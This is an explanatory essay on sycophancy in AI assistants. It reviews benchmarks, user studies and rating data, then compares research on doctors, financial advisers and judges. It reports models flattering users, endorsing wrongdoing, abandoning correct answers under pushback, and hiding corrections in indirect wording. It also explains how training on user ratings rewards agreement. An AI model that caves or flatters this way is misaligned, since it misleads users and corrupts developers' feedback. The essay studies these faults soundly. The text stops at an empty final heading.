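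Two results fit Bayes' rule less well. Models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than the same claim from a friend or stranger, though nothing suggested that the user knew more. Most models also shifted nearly as much when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool itself returned it, though a user can misreport a result or make one up. *BASIL* (2025) uses the first comparison to measure sycophancy. It calculates how much more a model's probability for an outcome shifts when the user predicts it than when an unspecified third party does, and checks whether the shift takes the model further from the Bayesian answer.

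Models can also err in the opposite direction. On a yes-or-no question, an adviser of a given reliability should shift the odds by the same factor whether she agrees or disagrees with the model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave much more weight to opposing advice than to supporting advice. But choosing an answer also made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it, so the same model can be both stubborn and too sensitive to criticism.

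Shapira and colleagues tested whether expecting a reaction from the user affects a model's answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on correctness. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect either way. The researchers confirmed that the models understood the instructions by using comprehension questions and a side task in which the best choice depended on who would receive the answer.

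This is good evidence that deference doesn't depend on a user being present when the model answers. It is weaker evidence about where the deference came from, since a model that learned to agree because agreeable answers earned higher ratings could keep agreeing when no user is there.

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had answered wrongly and suggested the right answers to them, so that half of all the suggestions were correct.

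| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong one would accept 50% of suggestions overall. Sonnet 5 accepted 98% of suggestions from credible sources and 78% of those from users, so it accepted at least 96% and 56% of the wrong ones, respectively. Opus 5 accepted 27% of suggestions from credible sources, so it turned down at least 46% of the right ones, and it hardly distinguished those sources from the user. It would still look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measured only how often a model gives in.

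Accepting a wrong answer from a textbook can be reasonable. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available at the time, since the model has no access to the correct answer. Textbooks are usually right, so Sonnet 5's 98% is easier to defend than its 78%, much of which came from changes made after only "I believe the answer is C". The prompts also told the models to return only the option letter. Given Lee's results, both models might have done better if allowed to write out their reasoning.

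Deference to users and useful revision also seem to depend on some of the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models to zero, choosing ones that supported deference to users. The models deferred less to users and performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, including correct ones, which suggests that training models against deferring to users could reduce useful revision too.

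### Tests of caving

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. It called a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy. Progressive changes occurred in 43.5% of cases and regressive changes in 14.7%, so about three quarters of these changes led to the right answer. Both figures are shares of all cases, so they can't be used as *c* and *k* in the break-even rule.

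*FIGS* (2026) criticises the use of a single label for changed answers because it mixes caving with warranted corrections. Separating changes that improve the answer from those that worsen it helps only partly, since a model that drops a wrong answer merely because the user sounds displeased will drop a right one for the same reason. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures something closer to what users need, called correction selectivity, which means accepting correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

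The wording of the objections affected SycEval's results too. Fanous and colleagues used four strengths of objection: plain disagreement, a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fabricated citation. They also compared objections made before and after the model had answered, and concluded that the early ones caused more sycophancy. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two weaker strengths only the early objections named an alternative answer. In their tests of three small open models, naming an answer made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to follow the user. When both early and late objections named one, models gave in less often to the early objections in three of the five comparisons.

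An objection that names another answer should have some effect, because it shows which answer the user thinks is correct. A bare "are you sure?" may lower the model's confidence without making any other answer more likely than its own. SycEval's basic objection also included a demand for a concise response, which may have discouraged the rechecking that produced most of Lee's corrections.

UNESCO and University College London published a larger test of whether AI models abandon correct answers when challenged in November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers challenged correct climate answers from 15 models in three steps: simple disagreement, claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Das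 (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and that about eight in ten concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

If that fall refers only to answers that had been right, the models abandoned about a third of them. On that reading, simple disagreement overturned about 26% of the answers, while claimed expertise and fabricated evidence together overturned only about 9% of the rest. A Bayesian would expect the later steps to have more effect, because they offer something that looks like a reason. Selection explains part of the contrast, since the answers left after the first step were probably the ones the models were most confident in.

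The researchers challenged only right answers, so the test measures *k* but not *c*. This matters less for climate questions, because the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. If users objected to every answer, a model that was 92% accurate and gave up a third of its right answers would lose about 30 points of accuracy, and could regain at most 8 by correcting all its mistakes. If it corrected half of them, users would have to be nearly eight times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one before their objections improved its accuracy. But people who reject mainstream climate science are likely to object mostly to right answers.

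Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, quotes UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, who concludes that AI is "weak and fallible". It is unclear how far that applies to any particular assistant. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models tested and gives no separate results for each. Illingworth tried three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 27 conversations. None of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection, but with only nine conversations each, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 28%.

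Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. Very few climate scientists would dispute a settled finding, so when a self-described climate scientist does, the assistant has more reason to doubt the credentials than the finding.

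## How users respond to being contradicted

Correcting users helps only if they notice the correction and take it seriously, and it does harm if it offends them or drives them to a more agreeable assistant. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly by having people talk to chatbots about quarrels and relationships. People have strong feelings about these subjects, and the assistant usually gets only one side of the story.

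### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. According to the abstract, the models endorsed users "49% more often than humans", which news reports have interpreted both as a relative increase and as a gap in percentage points. The counts in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) show that it means percentage points. Among replies that took an explicit side, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models 87% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 77% to 94%. The gap is about 48 points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The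 Decoder also interprets the figure as percentage points and reports gaps of 38 to 55 points for individual models.

These percentages exclude most of the replies, which took no clear side. Across all replies, the human advisers explicitly declined to endorse the action in 19%, and the models in only 2% to 7%. This is the closest available comparison of disagreement rates between people and assistants. The human rate is not necessarily the right one, because Reddit users had voted for most of the human answers and may favor bluntness.

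Two further tests used cases where agreement was harder to defend. For the first, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people ask strangers who was at fault in their quarrels, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The second used statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. Nearly everyone in these two sets was presumably in the wrong, so the tests measure only how often the models failed to correct someone. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

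Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight turns talking with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict of their own. The table gives the difference, on seven-point scales, between people who got agreement and people who got criticism.

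| Effect of agreement | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, named source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

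The live chat results are hard to interpret because the experiment compared a flatterer with a contrarian. Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to regard the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to regard them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. They also deliberately chose conflicts in which either party might have a case, so some of the people whom the critical chatbot persuaded to make amends may have had nothing to apologise for. They didn't include a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell which of the two chatbots influenced people more. The first two experiments are better evidence of harm, since there the forum had judged the behaviour to be wrong.

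Participants in the live chat rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. These differences are modest, given that the other chatbot found fault with people's conduct for a whole conversation. The 13% difference equals 0.61 points on a 7-point scale, which implies that the criticised group's average willingness to use the chatbot again was about 4.7, above the midpoint of 4.

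A warm tone may reduce the penalty further. In the first experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so friendly criticism was as effective as cold criticism. Tone did affect moral trust, or belief in the adviser's integrity. Taking the reader's side raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded like a machine, but by almost nothing when it sounded like a friend. That difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that an assistant can deliver an unwelcome verdict kindly without losing much trust.

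Participants were poor at spotting the flattery. About 7% of those who chatted with the agreeable version said without prompting that it was fair or objective, compared with about 8% for the critical version. In the second experiment, participants rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them than when the same replies were labelled as AI, but the replies affected their judgement about equally in both cases.

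All of this concerns a single conversation. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Repeated use might therefore strengthen the effects, unless people learn to discount the praise.

### Enjoyment, learning and changed minds

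Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, compared a popular chatbot with no special instructions to one that validated users' views and one that challenged them. According to Jason Lee's Korean account of the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with one of the three.

People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to come back. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts more fully. People liked and enjoyed the ordinary chatbot about as much as the validating one, and talking to it took about as much mental effort. Making the ordinary chatbot more challenging would therefore probably make it less appealing.

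The evidence of learning is weaker. Long replies may be a sign of thought, as Hall and Hart treat them, but people whose conduct is in question also have more to explain. A man who writes three paragraphs on why he shouldn't have to phone his girlfriend first may have examined his reasons or just listed them. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't. A test of learning would need a question with a known answer, or a second interview some weeks later.

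Contradicting users about politics did less good. Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with about 3,000 people (also covered in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). Chatbots instructed to validate people made their political views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, disagreeable chatbots made people enjoy the conversation less and want to return less, but left their views as extreme as before.

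An ideal reasoner would also ignore a chatbot that disagrees with everything, unless it gave a good argument. Participants in the live chat about quarrels did not ignore their chatbot, perhaps because people hold their view of one missed party less firmly than their political views.

The critical chatbots in these experiments were told to challenge people whether or not they were right, so the experiments don't show how people would react to an assistant that contested only wrong premises. Such an assistant would contradict most people less often, and it would usually have a reason they could check. The baker might not enjoy hearing that she will owe tax on her profit, but she can look up the rule and would probably rather know before the bill arrives.

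### What a rating can show

In a 2026 study, Anthropic looked for conversations that might lead people to hold less accurate beliefs, adopt values that were not their own, or act in ways they would not otherwise have chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 graded about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, most often because Claude had validated something the user already thought. It found a severe risk of distorted actions in one in 6,000. An example is a user who asks Claude to write a confrontational message to a partner and sends it unchanged. Mild cases of each kind occurred in one conversation in 50 to 70.

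Anthropic then applied the same grading to a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, for all three kinds of risk. Approval was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's value judgements or on messages it had drafted. Some of these users wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

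This is weaker evidence than a study that asks the same people twice, because Anthropic compared different conversations and users choose whether to press the button. Someone whose Claude-written message went down well has little reason to return and mention it, while someone whose girlfriend has just blocked him may have more reason to. The fall in approval could therefore overstate how often people come to regret such advice, but it does show that people who approve of advice at the time may not approve of it later.

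Ratings are good evidence about things a user can judge when she gives them. She knows whether a reply was rude, wasted her time or disputed something in her own line of work. She usually can't tell when the assistant failed to correct her, because she would have to know that she was wrong. The baker might give her forecast a thumbs-up in January and discover the missing tax line in April. In the threshold rule, an immediate rating reflects much of the downside of contradicting people, *C*, but little of the benefit of correcting them, *B*.

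Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 30% of replies that contradict them and to 10% of all others, without knowing which contradictions are warranted. Assistants A and B, which both contest 12.5% of premises, would each get a thumbs-down on 12.5% of their replies, while an assistant that never contested anything would get one on 10%. The assistant that never disagreed would score best, and A, whose disagreements are mostly right, would score the same as B, whose disagreements are mostly wrong. A developer that trains a model on such ratings passes the users' preference for agreement on to it.

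Waiting before asking for a rating would help where users later discover mistakes, as they do with tax. It would not help a man whose unfalsifiable theory of physics an assistant has encouraged, because nothing will happen to show him that he was wrong. In such cases, someone who knows the subject has to judge the reply.

Users have a real interest in being comforted. A woman who wants sympathy after a miserable day at work can reasonably rate a sympathetic reply highly, but a developer can't tell from her rating whether what comforted her was true.

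### Corrections that readers miss

A correction can also fail because the user doesn't recognise it as one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines this in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements from a multiple-choice test. In some prompts, they only asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms for an exam or a professor asked for academic papers, and mentioned the false statement as something they had read, heard or found.

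The models contested the statement in 65% of their replies to students and professors, but typically fewer than half of these replies said outright that it was false. The rest used indirect wording, such as saying that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that contested the statement did so only indirectly. In 29% of all replies to students and professors, and 60% of Gemini's, the model both affirmed and contested the statement, usually affirming it first. The average reply was 47 lines long, and only two or three of those lines contained a phrase contesting the statement.

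To see how readers responded, the researchers recruited 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. They told participants that the task was to choose the best search terms from five of the models' replies. Before and after reading each reply, participants rated the accuracy of the statement it addressed, which was always false. Depending on the participant, the replies refuted the statement explicitly, criticized it indirectly, affirmed it and then criticized it indirectly, or only affirmed it.

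For English and German readers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the false statement's accuracy ratings. After indirect criticism, readers in each language rated the statement inaccurate 29% of the time. Explicit refutation raised this to 47% in English and 44% in German, so more than half the time readers still rated the statement accurate or took no view. Many readers had evidently mistaken a correction for agreement or a neutral remark.

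Only affirmation followed by indirect criticism changed Chinese readers' ratings significantly, an odd difference from the other results. This may be because Chinese readers are more used to indirect criticism, or because those in the study were better educated than the English and German readers. It could also be chance, since there were only about 25 people in each group and five statements per language.

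The study has other limits. The replies came from real models, so the explicit ones may have differed from the indirect ones in more than wording. Participants were also looking for search terms on technical subjects and had no stake in the answer, whereas the baker would read a forecast for her own shop more carefully. But the researchers chose replies with the relevant phrases in the first fifth of the text, so readers might do worse with a correction near the end.

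These results make any count of disagreements less certain. A researcher reading transcripts would record that the models contested 65% of the false statements. If half of those replies were explicit, and readers responded as the English speakers did, only about 25% of the statements would be both contested by the model and recognised as inaccurate by the reader. Even that figure overstates the models' effect, because some readers already doubted the statements. Assistant A contests 80% of wrong premises, but its users would take in corrections to only about 37% of all wrong premises if they responded at the rate for explicit refutation.

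Transcripts can mislead in the other direction too, since users may take a neutral reply as approval, as they did in trials by Cheng and colleagues. Graders also find such replies hard to classify. In the preprint, two people agreed only 49% of the time when sorting replies into explicit approval, implicit approval, neutrality and disapproval, but 84% of the time when they had only to separate explicit approval from disapproval. Anyone publishing a disagreement rate should therefore state whether it includes hedged replies and, ideally, how many readers noticed the disagreement.

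Gentle wording can be a good choice. "Please check the label before the next dose" tells the reader gently but exactly what to do. An assistant can also state its uncertainty explicitly, by saying that it doubts a particular figure and that the doubt matters. Indirect wording fails when it leaves the reader to work out that the assistant is questioning something she said. The assistant should begin its reply to the baker by saying that she will owe tax on the profit, and then give the forecast. A remark on line 30 that the treatment of retained profits can be complex would count as contesting her premise, but she might well miss it.

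The researchers also tried starting the models' replies with "Wait a minute". With this opening, the models contested more of the false statements, and often did so more directly, but they also contested more true statements.

### Who should set the level

If people dislike being contradicted, they might leave for an assistant that does it less. The companies hold the records that would show this and have published little about it. The public evidence consists of complaints, which point both ways. Users objected to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. That summer, OpenAI replaced its older model with GPT-5. Eisikovits and Turner recall in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* that many subscribers complained about losing the older model's warm and agreeable tone. OpenAI gave them access to the older model again.

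The subscribers in the second episode may have missed the warmth more than the agreement, so the episode may not show that contradiction drives customers away. In the comparison with human advisers, GPT-5 and a 2024 version of GPT-4o each endorsed users' actions in 91% of the replies that took a side. Complaints also come from the people who care most, and don't show how many others left quietly or stayed.

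TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes some people who set their chatbots to be more direct and others who enjoy the flattery. The MIT project on adjustable sycophancy could show which users benefit from which level. LaMontagne explains that its researchers, Aral, Raux and Zuo, distinguish *numerical* sycophancy, which moves the answer itself towards what the user believes, from *verbal* sycophancy, which adds flattery or reassurance and can accompany a correct answer.

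Their project, which has no results yet, first measures both kinds of sycophancy in leading models. It then varies them separately to see how far people's opinions shift, and finally checks whether people make better or worse decisions. The researchers also ask participants how confident they were at the start and whether they noticed the sycophancy. They suspect the best level depends on the user. A nervous new employee might use good advice better if it came with encouragement, whereas an experienced manager might trust a plainer assistant more.

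A setting could change what an assistant does. Jason Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 74%. But the people who need such an instruction may not choose it. In Anthropic's study, people who had adopted false beliefs were pleased with their conversations. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports research in which people preferred chatbots with personalities like their own, which doesn't suggest they would choose the one best at correcting them.

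If users can switch corrections off, a large share of mistakes could go uncorrected even when the average user looks well served. Suppose a fifth of users are overconfident and 30% of their premises are wrong, compared with 5% for everyone else, so 10% of all premises are wrong. If 60% of the overconfident users and 10% of the others switch corrections off, only 20% of all users will have done so, but they will account for 40% of the wrong premises.

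Denying users the choice also causes problems. Adults are entitled to decide what advice they want, and people who can't make an assistant correct them less may switch to one that never corrects anyone. A novelist who asks for no comments on her grammar until the draft is finished has a good reason. She is asking the assistant not to volunteer corrections, which is different from asking it to call a bad sentence good.

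The distinction between verbal and numerical sycophancy suggests a limit on any such setting. Users could choose how much warmth and encouragement they get, and which minor mistakes the assistant points out. The facts in an answer should stay the same at every setting, and the assistant should still mention an error that could seriously harm the user or hurt somebody else. Some users would still get corrections they didn't ask for, but not many if the assistant can tell a serious mistake from a trivial one.

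How much disagreement users want also depends on when they are asked. Someone choosing a setting on a quiet afternoon may well want an assistant that stops him from sending a furious email, but an hour into the argument he may want the opposite. A developer could give more weight to the earlier choice by making any reduction in candour take effect only in the next conversation, so that the user can't switch off an objection at the moment he hears it.

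## What research on human advisers shows

Doctors, financial advisers and analysts also have to correct people who rate, hire or pay them, and researchers have spent decades studying how they handle this. In some studies, researchers decided an actor's needs in advance and sent the actor to an adviser, so they knew when the adviser should have disagreed.

### Doctors and patients' requests

Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*, surveyed patients after about 1,300 visits to 56 family doctors at a Californian academic health centre. Patients asked for something, such as a drug, test or referral, in 68% of visits, and doctors granted 85% of the requests. Patients who were refused a referral, a painkiller, another new drug or a laboratory test rated their doctor roughly 9 to 20 percentile points lower than patients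 who got what they asked for did.

Refusing a request can lower a doctor's rating a lot for that visit but only a little on average. A doctor who refused one request in every ten visits, and lost 20 points each time, would lower her average by 2 points. Ratings are only one reason to give in. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, a survey of 1,050 American physicians, describes several pressures on a doctor whose patient wants an inappropriate treatment. Satisfaction scores can affect doctors' income, patients in managed care may suspect that a refusal is about money, and doctors think refusing takes longer than agreeing. The time pressure hardly applies to an AI assistant, because a longer conversation with one user doesn't keep others waiting.

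A patient who leaves without a prescription may be annoyed about not getting the drug, even if she accepts the doctor's reasons. *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round* measures disagreement more directly. It covers 466 hospital patients whose ward rounds touched on sensitive topics. Of the 55 whose doctors disagreed with them, 41 (75%) reported low satisfaction, compared with 213 of the other 411 (52%). But satisfaction was also lower when the patient disagreed with the doctor, when the round was long and when the patient knew little about their own care. A round that was already going badly could have caused both the disagreement and the low satisfaction.

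Neither study shows whether the doctors were right, but Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) could tell because they scripted the patients' symptoms. For *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, they sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 doctors in three American cities. The actors portrayed major depression, which often warrants an antidepressant, in half of the visits. In the other half they portrayed adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event, which doctors don't usually treat with antidepressants. The actors asked for Paxil by name, asked about medicine in general terms, or made no request.

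| What the actor asked for | Antidepressant prescribed, major depression | Antidepressant prescribed, adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

The doctors could tell the two conditions apart when the actor asked for nothing (a *d*′ of about 0.8), and did so slightly better when the actor asked about medicine in general (about 1.0). When the actor named Paxil, they prescribed about equally often for both conditions, so their *d*′ was roughly zero. Each percentage comes from only about 50 visits and is uncertain by up to 14 points. Still, naming a drug seems to have made the doctors worse at telling the conditions apart, as well as readier to prescribe. Language models also follow users more often when an objection names an alternative answer.

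*Serotonin and Depression*, a critique of antidepressant advertising, cites the adjustment disorder result as a sign that adverts can interfere between doctor and patient. But in the depression result, requests improved care. Only 56% of the actors portraying major depression received minimally acceptable care (a drug, a referral or an early follow-up) when they made no request, compared with at least 90% when they made one. The doctors were undertreating depression, and patients' requests corrected this. An assistant trained to resist what users want would lose such corrections.

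Another argument for giving patients the drug they ask for is that it may work better if they expect it to. Almasi and Stafford suggest this in *What Are the Public Health Effects of Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising?* (Almasi, Stafford and colleagues, 2006), a debate about whether such adverts do more good than harm. Most of the questions people bring to an assistant involve no equivalent of this placebo effect. For example, expecting to owe no tax doesn't reduce a user's tax bill.

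Some patients would rather be told no. In a Turkish survey, *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine*, some people disagreed that they would be pleased if their doctor granted their request for antibiotics. These people scored higher on a test of health literacy. If this holds for AI assistants, the users who least need correction are the most willing to accept it.

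### Financial advisers and unsound portfolios

In medicine, doing what the patient asks is usually also convenient for the doctor, so it is hard to tell deference from self-interest. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) separated the two in *The Market for Financial Advice* by training people to pose as clients and show financial advisers different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that earns advisers money, such as chasing returns (buying whatever has recently gone up). Others held a large stake in the client's employer, or low-fee index funds, neither of which earns an adviser much.

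The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

The advisers contradicted the last group without good reason, and they encouraged returns-chasing when they should have corrected it. They were willing to contradict a client when it paid them to, so "yes-men" is the wrong description.

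An assistant earns no commission on a fund, but its developer has commercial interests, so the closest parallel would be an assistant that recommended its developer's products. A tester could copy the audit by giving the assistant sound and unsound plans, some of which would benefit the developer, and checking whether benefit to the developer predicted the assistant's advice better than the soundness of the plan did.

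### How evaluation produces conformity

Self-interest can make an adviser agree even when nobody is selling anything. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) explains how this happens when a supervisor judges a worker's performance subjectively. Suppose a manager asks an analyst how many customers a new shop will attract. The true number won't be known for years, but the manager wants the analyst to work hard on the estimate now.

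She can check his estimate only against her own rough one, so she pays him more the closer the two are. This rewards effort, because her estimate is correlated with the truth and a careful analyst will usually come closer to it than a lazy one. But the analyst also picks up hints about what she thinks. If his research points to 400 customers and he suspects that she expects 600, he does best to report something in between, perhaps 480. She then takes his report as independent support for her optimism, though it partly reflects her own opinion.

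This happens because the firm rewards the analyst's effort using a measure that includes the manager's own opinion. It can happen even if the manager doesn't enjoy flattery and the analyst isn't timid. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they will have less reason to work hard. The firm may also centralise its decisions more, since reports from subordinates are less useful.

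People who have only their own beliefs to judge an assistant's answers by are in the same position as the manager. The baker would mark down a correct tax line for the same reason the manager would mark down 400.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that subjective evaluation doesn't make conformity inevitable. A well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. This is encouraging for developers, who can design their reward schemes as they like, although rewarding an assistant for thumbs-up ratings falls far short of an optimal contract.

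### How reputation produces contrarianism

An adviser who wants to appear capable faces a different temptation. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) models a judge who rules on a case in which earlier decisions point one way. The judge also has private information, and its accuracy depends on her ability. She knows how able she is, but outsiders don't, and she wants whoever decides on promotions to think she is capable.

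Able judges have accurate information, so they have good reason to depart from precedent more often than weak judges do. Observers therefore think more highly of a judge's ability when she contradicts precedent. This leads somewhat less able judges to contradict it too, in cases where they should follow it. The risk of an appeal limits this, because the losing side appeals more often when a ruling breaks with precedent, and a reversal shows that the judge was wrong. The least able judges follow precedent because they expect a higher court to reverse them otherwise.

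Let *q* be the probability that precedent is right and *t* the probability that the judge's own information is right. When the two conflict and no appeal is possible, a judge who only wants to be right should contradict precedent if *t* is greater than *q*. Levy's careerist judge uses a lower cut-off for *t*, which never rises above 0.625 however reliable precedent becomes. For example, if precedent is right 95% of the time and her conflicting information is right 70% of the time, she contradicts precedent even though, by Bayes' rule, it still has an 89% chance of being right.

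The table shows this calculation for 1,000 first rulings, using Levy's assumption that *t* is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. It uses the maximum cut-off for the careerist, so it understates how often careerists in this model would contradict.

| | Judge who wants to be right | Careerist judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong precedents contradicted, of 50 | 5 | 30 |
| Sound precedents contradicted, of 950 | 2 | 134 |
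| Share of contradictions that are warranted | 67% | 19% |

The careerist catches six times as many wrong precedents but gives more than three times as many wrong rulings overall. A developer who trained a model to do well on a benchmark containing only false premises would be rewarding the careerist's behavior.

Appeals should also make a judge who cares only about the outcome slightly more willing to contradict precedent, if appealing takes no time or money. When she is evenly split between following precedent and contradicting it, she should contradict it, because that ruling is more likely to be appealed and therefore more likely to be corrected if it is wrong. Similarly, an assistant can contest a premise on weaker grounds if the user can easily check it.

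Levy then compares two kinds of evaluators who choose judges for promotion. Outsiders to the profession learn whether a ruling was right only if somebody appeals, while senior judges can find out for themselves. In the model, candidates contradict precedent more wastefully when senior judges evaluate them, even though senior judges are better informed. Weak judges lose a reason to hold back, because contradicting precedent brings no extra risk of exposure when the evaluator can check every ruling.

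Users resemble the outsiders. The baker will probably look up the tax rule only if the assistant tells her she is wrong. Her checking discourages careless contradictions but not careless agreement. Expert graders who check everything would catch both, as long as they gave credit only for being right, not for seeming independent. Levy's evaluator can't separate the two, because he is trying to infer the judge's talent and contradiction is evidence of it.

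People who receive advice can be contrarian too. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) studies decision makers who want to appear able. They contradict the recommendations they receive too often, and some don't ask for advice even when it is free. Their advisers, who may care only about the result, foresee this and distort what they report. An earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), reaches much the same conclusions without assuming that the decision maker and adviser compete for pay or a job. An AI assistant could learn to distort its advice in the same way if its users habitually discounted what it told them. It might call a moderate risk serious so that they gave it moderate attention, which would mislead any user who took the assistant at its word.

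These models seem to predict opposite errors. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) derives both from one model. In that model, managers who know no more about their own ability than anyone else follow the crowd, while managers with enough private knowledge of their ability depart from it too often. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* finds field evidence of the second error in an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts. The survey controlled what participants were told about the average forecast, and they tended to move away from that average.

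Training can reward a language model for the same behaviour that careers reward in human advisers. If raters reward answers that match their beliefs, the model is more likely to agree too often, like Prendergast's analyst. If they reward answers that sound independent and can't check them, it is more likely to disagree too often, like Levy's judge.

### How far people follow advice they disagree with

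People may change their opinion only a little even when an adviser has good reason to disagree with them. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people factual questions with numerical answers, showed them somebody else's estimate and let them revise their own. People moved towards the advice but gave it less weight than their own first opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call *egocentric discounting*.

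Suppose a man thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1850, and an adviser correctly tells him 1869. If he gives the advice a weight of 30%, he will settle on about 1856, which cuts his error by less than a third. Averaging the two dates would have brought him closer.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. People who knew more about the subject also discounted it more. Using advice still improved people's accuracy, though by less than it could have. The effect of distance is a problem for anyone correcting a large mistake, because accurate advice will be far from the person's first opinion. For example, someone who guessed 1800, was advised 1870, and gave that advice a weight of only 10% would end up at 1807.

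His response makes sense, because when two estimates are 69 years apart, at least one is badly wrong, and he knows his own reasons but not the adviser's. The advice in these experiments was only a number, whereas an assistant can also give reasons. The baker's case also differs because she either owes tax or doesn't, so she can't move her answer 30% of the way towards the advice. But she can become less sure that she doesn't owe tax, which may be enough to make her look it up.

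Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people formed an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. For an assistant, this would raise *C*, the harm from an unwarranted contradiction. Missed corrections would damage its reputation less, since users seldom discover them.

### Drug-safety alerts

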